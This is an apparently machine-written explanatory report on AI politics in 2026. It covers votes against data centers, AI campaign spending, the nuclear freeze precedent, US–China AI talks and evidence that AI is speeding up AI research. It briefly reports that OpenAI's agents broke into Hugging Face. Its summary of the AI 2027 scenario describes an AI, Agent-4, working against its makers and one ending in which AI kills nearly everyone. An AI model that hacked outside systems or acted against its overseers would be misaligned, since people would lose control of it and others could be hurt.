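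Scarcity also makes existing sites more valuable. National Law Review's lawyers expect owners of approved and operating data centers to face less competition and charge higher rents. The companies that already have the most capacity may therefore lose less from the bans than newcomers. In Gan's model, fewer competitors would make the AI race slower and safer, though Ohio voters were not seeking that outcome.

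### The Texas grid and statewide limits

A state has more leverage than a town because a developer cannot avoid its rules by moving a few miles. Texas has more than 400 data centers, which use about 8% of its electricity. Slade and colleagues, writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, report that Governor Greg Abbott had encouraged companies to come, but before the election he paused all new data center connections to the power grid during an energy audit. A pause like this can hold up a finished building that already has all its local permits. Developers can get around it by generating their own power, but they need turbines and fuel.

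Abbott then lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate statewide moratorium on new data centers. Democrats also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia after promising restrictions. The Week expects some of the winners to weigh voters' dislike of data centers against the money the centers bring, so they may do less than they promised.

Conserve Ohio wants to put its 25-megawatt limit into the state constitution. Ballotpedia (2026) reported that the group had planned a vote for 2026 but postponed it to 2027. The group would have needed 413,487 signatures to put the measure on the 2026 ballot, more than 3,000 times as many as the residents of Trenton needed.

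### How much AI mattered in the congressional elections

Democrats will control the House and the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. But in an October poll by The New York Times and Siena, fewer than 1% named AI and data centers as the most important issue. Gallup found that voters ranked the subject tenth out of 11, ahead of only climate change.

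These results are compatible because the questions differ. Voters in the exit poll could call AI a major factor and say the same about prices, health care and corruption, while the October poll allowed only one answer. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, so someone who worried only about electricity bills would count among the 56%.

State results suggest the answers reflected a general mood more than any one campaign. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reported that in Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50% to 45.1%. Yet 55% of Ohio voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, slightly below the national share and barely above the 53% in Mississippi.

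More Perfect Union counted at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had supported a national moratorium on data centers, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. Democrats gained seats across the country for many reasons, so we can't tell how many of the 17 won because of this position. The results may still change how politicians behave. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, endorsed a national moratorium the day after the election.

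On the Thursday after the vote, Nvidia's shares fell 9.3% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 9.8%. The election explains only part of the fall, because lenders were already nervous about AI spending and Nvidia had a scandal that week. A lasting fall would make it more expensive to raise money for new data centers.

### Campaign money on both sides

Published totals for AI campaign money vary because some are for money raised and others are for money spent. Leading the Future, the industry's main political network, said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its main committee reported $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission. The network also includes a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. The network's largest known donors include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, who together gave $25 million, and the founders of the venture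 capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It wants a single national framework for AI, which would preempt state laws.

Its main rival, Public First, supports stricter rules and opposes preemption. Anthropic reportedly gave $20 million to a nonprofit linked to the network, on the condition that nobody use the money for elections, and Amodei personally gave $1 million. So both networks got money from people who run frontier developers.

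The Intercept added up the federal filings shortly before the election. HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter, reports its results:

- The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries.
- By late October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million.
- Only 5% of their direct spending went to competitive general-election races, although Leading the Future still had $34 million available.

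About two-fifths of the primary money went into one race in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future had named him its first target and spent about $8.2 million against him, while Public First spent about $13.2 million for him. Bores lost with 35% to Micah Lasher's 39.1%, with 85% of the votes counted.

Bores lost even though his side outspent Leading the Future by $5 million, so his defeat is weaker evidence of the power of the industry's money than is often claimed. Lasher also had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and a group backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. The attacks may have helped Bores by letting him run as an opponent of the AI industry. In the general election, the two networks mostly stayed out of close races because, according to The Intercept, the industry had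 seen how unpopular data centers and AI were.

Musk spent far more than either network. Mother Jones puts his contributions to Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates at $474 million. The total does not separate out the money for pro-AI candidates. The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 on the ballot measures. If that is even roughly right, spending did little to make up for a lack of public support in these votes.

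### The case against local bans

The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation estimates that data centers will have brought $40 billion of investment to the state through 2030, along with jobs and tax revenue. The Chamber argues that towns with bans will lose their share. It has an interest in the outcome, since it worked with Trenton's officials against the ban there. Much of the investment also pays for equipment made elsewhere, so Ohioans will receive less than the full $40 billion. Data centers do bring in tax revenue, though, which a small town has few other ways to raise.

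Critics also say the 25-megawatt limit has no clear technical basis, relies on old figures for the size of a typical data center, and is hard to measure. A town might allow several small data centers that together use as much power as the large one it refused. But the limit does separate ordinary data centers from the huge ones that residents object to most.

People can also misunderstand a ban they vote for. Some of Trenton's voters may have thought they were stopping the building already under construction, and it could take years in court to settle whether they did. Urbana's taxpayers may have to pay for their city's resistance.

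The Cato Institute accepts that local communities should decide whether to allow data centers, even when they say no. It opposes a national ban, such as the one Senator Bernie Sanders wants, because it expects a ban to harm innovation and does not want the federal government to interfere in local land use. It also worries that the wider opposition to data centers could leave smaller companies short of computing power. That concern is fair, because a hospital's records and a frontier model can run in the same kind of building, and a limit on data centers does not distinguish between them.

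### A veto won for other reasons

People who voted for the measures mostly talked about electricity bills, water, noise, farmland and officials who had negotiated in secret. Many Americans also worry about AI itself. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw it as a threat to workers, and 58% of Ohio voters told NBC that it would hurt society. But none of these questions was about extinction or a loss of human control, so the votes can't be read as a mandate to prevent either.

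If Trenton blocks 225 megawatts of data center capacity, AI companies have that much less, whether residents feared superintelligence or the noise of cooling fans. People who care about existential risk could therefore delay AI development somewhat by supporting local campaigns, as long as the companies do not find the same capacity elsewhere.

A developer can remove local objections to a data center without changing the risk from AI. It can pay for its own power plant, muffle the fans and share its profits with the town. President Trump has already asked technology companies to promise to cover their own energy costs, and National Law Review advises developers to offer benefits early. Offering benefits worked in Harwood, where voters wanted to keep the tax revenue, but failed in Trenton, where voters turned down a tax cut. If companies make better offers, more towns may accept, and their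 residents would have no reason to ask for safety tests in return.

Local governments also have to justify a ban on local grounds. The county planning commission told St. Clair Township to specify its concerns about electricity, water, noise and public well-being. A ban based on the danger of superintelligence would probably be harder to defend in court.

Congress can connect the two issues more directly. In June 2026, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause the construction of new data centers until the law protects the public from the dangers of AI. Companies would then have to wait for Congress to pass safety rules before building, and could not end the pause by offering a town cheaper electricity. The bill went to committee and has not become law. Even if the new Congress passed it, President Trump could veto it.

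## Rivalry between states: the nuclear freeze campaign and US–China talks on AI

If Congress paused the construction of data centers, Chinese companies could keep building theirs. American voters faced a similar problem in the early 1980s, when millions of them tried to stop the nuclear arms race but could pressure only one of the two governments in it. Their nuclear freeze campaign is the closest well-studied precedent for a mass movement trying to influence a race between two powers.

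### A freeze on both sides

In 1979, several American peace groups wanted the United States to unilaterally stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, persuaded them to demand the same of the Soviet Union, which made the proposal much harder to dismiss as surrender. In April 1980, three of the groups and her own institute published her call for both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She considered the two arsenals roughly equal, so she believed neither country would fall behind.

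The campaign won its first vote that November, in 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts. On June 12, 1982, between 750,000 and a million people marched to Central Park in New York. Ten states voted on a freeze that fall, and only Arizona rejected it. Together with local votes held at the same time, these referendums covered about a third of the American electorate. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, calls this the largest referendum on a single issue in US history. Support for a freeze averaged 72% across five polls in 1983.

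These votes had no legal force over nuclear weapons. They only asked officials to propose a freeze to Moscow, whereas the data center votes of 2026 withheld land that companies needed. In May 1983, the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but it was nonbinding, and amendments had made its wording unclear. The Senate, where Republicans had a majority, rejected a similar resolution. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost 49 states to President Reagan, who never negotiated a freeze.

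### Whether the campaign changed Reagan's policy

The White House took the campaign seriously. Its communications director, David Gergen, recalled that many officials saw the campaign as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of Reagan's plans for defense. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, led a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies who toured the country arguing against it. Declassified memos in a book by Henry Maar, which David Cortright reviewed in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (2022), show the same alarm. But officials who fear a movement may oppose it without changing their policy.

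Wittner thinks the policy did change. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement that earlier presidents negotiated. In April 1982, soon after two senators introduced a freeze resolution, he began saying that a nuclear war could not be won and should not be fought. In the fall of 1983, he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should meet the Soviet leader and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. This remark is good evidence for Wittner's view because Reagan himself linked the political pressure to a change of policy.

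*Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson, 2011) argues that Wittner gives the movement too much credit. Reagan had supported abolishing atomic weapons as early as 1945, when he was an actor, and as president he believed an arms buildup would force the Soviet Union to accept deep cuts. His advisers treated the freeze as a threat to his electoral coalition. They never seriously considered the proposal, and they tried to separate its religious supporters from its secular organizers by emphasizing abortion and school prayer. Peterson also finds that the movement had lost its strength before the 1984 election, while the main treaties came in 1987 and 1991.

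Pressure from the movement may even have encouraged a new weapons program, the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles. In Peterson's account, the White House attacked the freeze after Republican losses in the 1982 midterms, and this effort culminated in March 1983, when Reagan announced the program. Disagreement over it prevented a much larger arms deal at the Reykjavik summit in 1986.

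In a 1998 book on protest and American arms control, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argued more narrowly that public pressure can push a government into negotiations. The dates fit this claim better than they fit Wittner's. Talks on medium-range missiles began in November 1981 and talks on long-range weapons in June 1982, while the protests were still growing.

Protesters also seem to have supplied the terms of one treaty. Just before the first talks began, Reagan offered to cancel the new American missiles planned for Western Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own medium-range missiles. That evening, according to an article by Wittner on the History News Network, Richard Burt of the State Department told the peace activist Mary Kaldor, "We got the idea of the 'zero option' from your banners". The administration meant the offer to weaken the protests, and many officials expected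 Moscow to refuse, as it did at first. In 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate these missiles on both sides, and the offer became the basis of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

Neither treaty would have been likely without Gorbachev. Wittner points out that Gorbachev often met Western peace campaigners and said their ideas had influenced his own. But Gorbachev also needed to cut military spending, and the campaigners had no part in choosing him as leader.

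Some of the campaign's defenders also took part in it. Cortright, for example, ran SANE, the peace group that merged with the freeze campaign in 1987. Stan Riveles, a retired American arms negotiator from outside the campaign, agreed with Wittner's broad argument at a Wilson Center event but disagreed with him on important points. On this evidence, the campaign probably softened Reagan's language and helped bring him into talks, but probably did not cause the treaties by itself.

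The campaign's allies had a clearer success in Congress, which controls military spending and could cut weapons programs without Soviet agreement. According to Cortright, five years of lobbying helped reduce the number of MX missiles from 200 to 50.

### What carries over to AI

Forsberg's central idea applies well to AI. People who would oppose a one-sided halt may accept a mutual one, and neither side has to trust the other's intentions if each can check that the other has stopped. One of Reagan's main objections to a nuclear freeze was that it would preserve a Soviet "margin of superiority". This objection is weaker for AI because a simultaneous pause in development would preserve an American lead, so China would have more reason to object than the United States.

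Other differences make AI harder to stop:

- **Copying.** Under the INF Treaty, inspectors confirmed the destruction of 2,692 missiles. A developer can copy a model's weights onto another computer, and no inspector could be certain of having found every copy. A freeze on training new models would be easier to check than a ban on existing ones.
- **Ownership.** Reagan and Gorbachev controlled their countries' weapons. Private companies build most advanced AI, so a president who agreed to a pause would also need the power to impose it on them. But companies give the public more ways to apply pressure, because they depend on staff, customers and permits.
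- **Benefits.** Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, point out that hundreds of millions of people already use AI and can easily see its benefits, while its costs are often hidden. Nobody lost a useful service when a factory stopped making warheads.
- **Speed.** The INF Treaty took six years to negotiate. Starting from September 2026, the same timetable would produce an AI treaty in late 2032.

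The American public still has more freedom to pressure its government than the rival state's public does, as it did during the nuclear freeze campaign. Reagan faced elections, churches and a free press, while the Soviet government could build weapons without organized opposition. In 1982, Soviet authorities confined Sergei Batovrin, who had founded an independent peace group in Moscow, to a psychiatric hospital. Demanding restraint from both countries partly answers the worry that protest weakens only the country where people are freer to protest, but someone still has to persuade the other government.

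The freeze campaign's supporters were also voting on the danger of nuclear war itself, whereas most opponents of data centers in 2026 had concerns other than the danger of AI. In September 1981, 70% of Americans told Gallup that nuclear war was a real possibility.

### The argument that China will do it anyway

Many American politicians and executives say any slowdown would hand the lead in AI to China. Their strongest argument is that the lead is small, six to nine months by most estimates, and that domestic pressure slows only one competitor, because American voters, courts and employees can restrain American companies but not Chinese ones. A Chinese promise to slow down might be impossible to check. If AI soon gives its owner a lasting military advantage, or starts rapidly improving itself, the United States could lose the lead briefly and never regain it. The world would then face much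 the same danger of an accident, with an authoritarian government controlling the most powerful systems.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made part of this argument in November when he said that staying ahead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

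A simple calculation shows how much the size of a slowdown matters. Suppose American developers lead by G months of progress at today's pace, and from now on American and Chinese developers move at fractions u and c of that pace. China catches up after

G / (c − u) months.

If the United States has a seven-month lead and China continues at full speed, a complete American halt would use up the lead in seven months. If American developers slowed to three-quarters of their present pace, the lead would last 28 months. If chip shortages also slowed China to nine-tenths of its pace, the lead would last almost four years. A six-week American halt followed by a return to full speed would cut the lead from seven months to about five and a half.

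So the argument is right about a long halt by the United States alone, but wrong about "any" slowdown. The calculation probably overstates China's speed, because Chinese developers learn from American models and published research, and would have less to learn from if American progress slowed. The calculation could also be too optimistic, because if AI starts doing most AI research, the pace of progress will change quickly and a lead measured in months may mean little.

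Bessent also said China was probably "many years behind" in building its own advanced chips. If he is right, American developers can be more cautious than his remarks about the lead suggest.

#### What China has said and done

The Chinese government already requires security assessments for many public chatbots, so Chinese companies work under some restraint. President Xi Jinping has also asked for cooperation on safety. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, he said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Chinese state news report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

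Statements like this are weak evidence that China would accept a slowdown. China has a reason to favor rules that restrain the leading country. Its domestic rules apply mainly to services for the public, so they would not necessarily stop a company from training a dangerous model in private. But the zero option shows that a government can be held to an offer it made largely for effect. An American president who proposed a mutual limit would at least find out whether Xi would accept one.

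#### Whether each side could check the other

Private experts helped solve a similar problem in the 1980s. In 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences and placed seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The project showed that Moscow would tolerate foreign monitors on its territory, at a time when the two governments had not yet agreed on any.

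For AI, inspectors could start with computing power. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a city, so satellites and utility records could help locate the sites. Inspectors could then count the chips. Without seeing private data, they would find it much harder to tell whether those chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, so a limit on computing power would need regular revision. Researchers have proposed hardware that records how a chip is used, but the United States and China have not tested such a system together. Verification could probably catch a very large secret training project, but it might miss a smaller one.

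#### Who benefits from the argument

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, traces the use of this argument to the mid-2010s. Companies and their allies used it against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. None of those measures would have paused frontier development. This history is a good reason to ask how much a particular rule would slow a company down, though the argument can be true even when it serves the interests of the companies making it.

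The idea of a race has also cost some companies money. The same concern about China led Washington to restrict chip exports, which closed a large market to Nvidia. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, expecting a rival to race can itself make racing the better choice.

### US–China talks in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the meeting ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry, however, kept writing "AI".

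The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and Washington would need a quick way to explain. But the governments had not publicly defined an "incident", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The word might cover a stolen model, a cyberattack or a market crash. Two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had also not said who would answer a warning or what would happen next.

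A channel is also useful only if both governments keep it open in a crisis. China suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it, but used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. On November 2 and 3, 2026, their militaries held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication, whose work is not specific to AI.

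The Shenzhen meeting produced one reported agreement on AI itself. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. These standards differ, because the second would allow autonomous weapons in smaller operations. The Chinese report quoted by Rediff describes only a general wish to keep AI under human control. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new agreement would extend that one if both governments confirm it.

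Neither government agreed to slow down. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the meeting, his administration had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to American chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thought Trump's confidence in the American lead had made him more willing to talk. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

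There is little sign that public pressure brought about these talks, but American voters may now be able to influence them through Congress. An editorial in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, suggests that the new Congress could use funding conditions or the annual defense bill to make the White House discuss specific limits with China, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command systems. Congress used its control of spending in a similar way against the MX missile. The new Congress could require American officials to negotiate, but not to reach an agreement, and Trump could veto the bill.

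### Influence inside China

People in China cannot vote out their leaders or openly organize a national campaign against AI, but they have changed some government decisions. In 2007, thousands of people in Xiamen marched against a planned chemical plant, and the authorities moved it elsewhere in the same province. In November 2022, people in many cities protested against COVID lockdowns, and the government lifted most restrictions within weeks. The virus was already spreading too fast for the lockdowns to work well, so the protests were probably only one cause.

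Both protests were about harm to people's daily lives. Officials would probably be less tolerant of a campaign against an industry they consider essential to national power. Moving the Xiamen plant also did not help the people who lived near its new site, and a local protest against a Chinese data center could similarly move the data center to another community.

Chinese scientists may have more influence than protesters. Yevgeny Velikhov, the Soviet physicist who helped arrange the American seismometers, was also an adviser to Gorbachev. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, has joined Western researchers in calling for international limits on dangerous AI. It is unclear how much China's leaders listen to him. Researchers at Chinese AI companies are also hard to replace, but protesting publicly would be much riskier for them than it was for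 Google's staff.

### The rest of the world

Nearly four in five people live outside the United States and China. Most of them have no vote in either country, and few work for a frontier developer. Their governments can regulate what companies sell to them, as the European Union does, or try to bring the two rivals together.

#### Britain's proposal

Britain is attempting the second of these through its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes both rivals. Prime Minister Andy Burnham first presented Britain as an "honest broker" in September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On November 30, the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four principles for a "Manchester Compact":

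- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes the institute as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems.

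Britain has expertise to offer. The institute's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But the four principles do not limit how fast companies can develop AI, and G20 agreements normally need every member's consent. The leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 27 and 28, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. The institute plans to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit, and other countries could adopt them without waiting for the compact.

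#### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly would give some people a more direct part in the discussion. Organizers choose members by lottery to resemble the wider population, and the members hear from experts before making recommendations. Patel and Wilson describe a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly that began in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, among others. Its organizers planned to start deliberations on AI in early 2026. Patel and Wilson both help run the project, so they are not neutral judges of its prospects.

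An assembly's influence depends on what politicians do with its advice. In 2017, an Irish assembly recommended a more liberal abortion law. Parliament took up the issue, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but his government then weakened or dropped many of them. No world parliament exists to take up a global assembly's advice on AI, so the assembly's organizers want a formal connection to an institution that can act. The assembly would need this connection to have more than symbolic influence.

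#### Countries that supply the chips

A few smaller countries supply chips or chipmaking machines that both the United States and China need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI processors use. If these governments acted together, they could require American and Chinese developers to follow safety rules as a condition of future chip sales. In principle, Dutch voters therefore have more collective leverage over AI than voters in most larger countries.

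So far, their governments have mostly used this leverage to help the United States. Under pressure from American officials, the Dutch government has not let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China since 2019. Using the same power against American companies would be much harder, because ASML depends on American parts, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defense. Refusing to sell would also take time to slow AI development, because developers could keep using the chips they already have.

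Countries that host data centers can refuse them land and electricity, as towns in Ohio have done, but the US government controls many of the chips they use. Its November rule requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Malaysian officials could therefore keep an American data center out, but could not supply a Chinese developer with the same chips without US permission.

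## AI research automated in private: speed, secrecy and few decision-makers

Treaties, elections and lawsuits take months or years, so they are little use against a change that happens faster. Recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI systems to build better AI systems, could be such a change. Amodei says it ranges from using models to write code that filters data, which developers have done for years, to "full recursive self-improvement", in which a model would build its successor without any human taking part. He thinks AI can't do the latter yet but may be able to soon. A company could do most of this work inside its own data centers, with models that nobody outside the company has seen.

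### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known account of such a speed-up, is a work of fiction meant as a forecast. It describes month by month how an invented American company, OpenBrain, might automate its own research. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The authors chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

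The scenario measures the speed-up with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain's researchers improve their algorithms as much in one week as they would in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms provide about half of AI progress, and the rest comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

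Computing power also limits the multiplier. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. But the copies also produce training exercises for skills that Agent-3 lacks, such as choosing which experiments are worth running. Each model helps train a better one, and by September the multiplier has reached 50.

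| Date in the scenario | Multiplier | What the public knows | Main decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Anyone can use Agent-1 once OpenBrain releases it | OpenBrain releases it because rivals are catching up |
| January and February 2027 | 3 | OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 secret from all but some staff and a few dozen officials, though Chinese spies know of it | The president decides not to nationalize OpenBrain |
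| March to May 2027 | 4 | Most academics, journalists and politicians underestimate the pace | The government requires security clearances for OpenBrain's staff |
| June and July 2027 | 10 | People can buy a weaker version of Agent-3 | The president sides with OpenBrain against rivals who want regulation |
| August 2027 | 25 | People know that something big is happening but disagree about what | The White House concentrates on beating China |
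| September 2027 | 50 | Agent-4 is secret | OpenBrain continues, although its staff can barely follow the work |

Outsiders have their best chances early in the story. Until the spring of 2027, OpenBrain still needs its researchers, and they could slow it down by refusing to work, as some of Google's engineers did in 2018. In May, the company sidelines or fires employees who sympathize with AI safety, because it fears they will leak information, and it loses little when they go. By June, losing all its human researchers would only halve its pace. So the staff lose most of their leverage before the public learns what they are building.

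Legislators also miss their chance to regulate. Rival companies ask for immediate regulation in July, but by then OpenBrain already has the president's support. Only 25% of Americans approve of the company, but the White House responds with job training and unemployment insurance and keeps racing. China, which is behind, wants an arms control treaty, but American diplomats turn down its approaches.

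In the scenario AI 2027, a whistleblower tells the press in October that an AI called Agent-4 seems to be working against its makers. A joint committee of executives and officials then votes on whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, and humans keep control. The endings differ by two members' votes, so each member has a great deal of control over the outcome, and everyone else can only try to influence those ten people.

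That conclusion depends partly on the story's assumptions. OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and the government helps keep its work secret. If several companies were almost level, as in December 2026, no single committee could decide for all of them, and rivals or their staff would have more opportunities to reveal what was happening.

### How much AI speeds up research now

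Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude now writes much of it. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily more useful work.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It compared the company's current pace with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the difference and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current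 acceleration to AI.

The estimate is very uncertain. METR thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. The index also overrepresents tasks whose answers are easy to check, which AI tends to learn fastest. And the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speedup.

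If the doubling is real, each researcher must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Because computing power for training is growing no faster than before, she reasons, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast to double overall progress. She then assumes that researchers' labor L and computing power for experiments C matter equally, so that

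rate of improvement in algorithms ∝ √(L × C).

If resources for experiments stay the same, making AI research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times the labor. Anthropic's staff guessed 12 times in an informal poll, which she considers surprisingly close, though METR regards that poll as very weak evidence. Cotra's figure also assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, and it would change a lot if they did not.

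Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company reaches when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic has not declared that AI has doubled its pace in a lasting way, but in a stock-market filing that Cotra quotes, it said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra believes it already has. The company has an obvious interest in how the question is settled, and METR's review of an earlier claim is a reason for caution. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's February case on the risks of automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too crude.

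Evidence from other companies points to slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI for real work. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it has published less. He and METR could both be right if Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, or if models are improving faster on well-defined problems than on ordinary research.

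People outside the companies would have found it hard to notice any acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that the pace has hardly changed, apart from a jump with Anthropic's Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for about four months in 2026. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the public waits about six months after Agent-2 is completed before anything comparable is released. But Mythos was not secret in the same way, since government agencies and the press knew about it well before June.

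### How the scenario's predictions have fared

For more than a year, the timeline in *AI 2027* looked too fast. In July 2025, the *AI 2027* team added a year and a half to its median forecast for when an AI could replace the best human programmers. In February 2026, the team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

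METR's report reversed that verdict. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which puts the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up this large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance in even their most aggressive model. They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give it up, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

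These forecasts should carry less weight than their confident tone suggests. The same group has changed its mind twice in 16 months, the second time mostly because of one estimate about one company. Its simpler methods give dates for the superhuman researcher that range from July 2027 to mid-2028. Naam's data on the length of real tasks that AI can complete also differ from the scenario, and that gap is growing.

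The scenario got some of the politics right. It put China about six months behind in mid-2026, close to most real estimates, and it described officials considering using the Defense Production Act to control AI companies, as Hegseth did in February 2026. It seems to have been wrong about who would call for restraint. Anthropic asked for limits while it was ahead, whereas in the story the leading company resists regulation and those falling behind want it.

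### How fast a law moves compared with AI

About 18 months separate the passage of New York's RAISE Act in June 2025 from its effective date, January 1, 2027. METR tracks AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. According to *AI 2027*, this length had doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate, 18 months is enough time for 4.5 doublings, so

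2^(18/4) ≈ 23.

If the best model could complete one-hour tasks when the act passed, its successors would complete 23-hour tasks, almost three working days, by the time the act applied. At the slower rate METR found for 2019 to 2024, a doubling every seven months, they would complete six-hour tasks.

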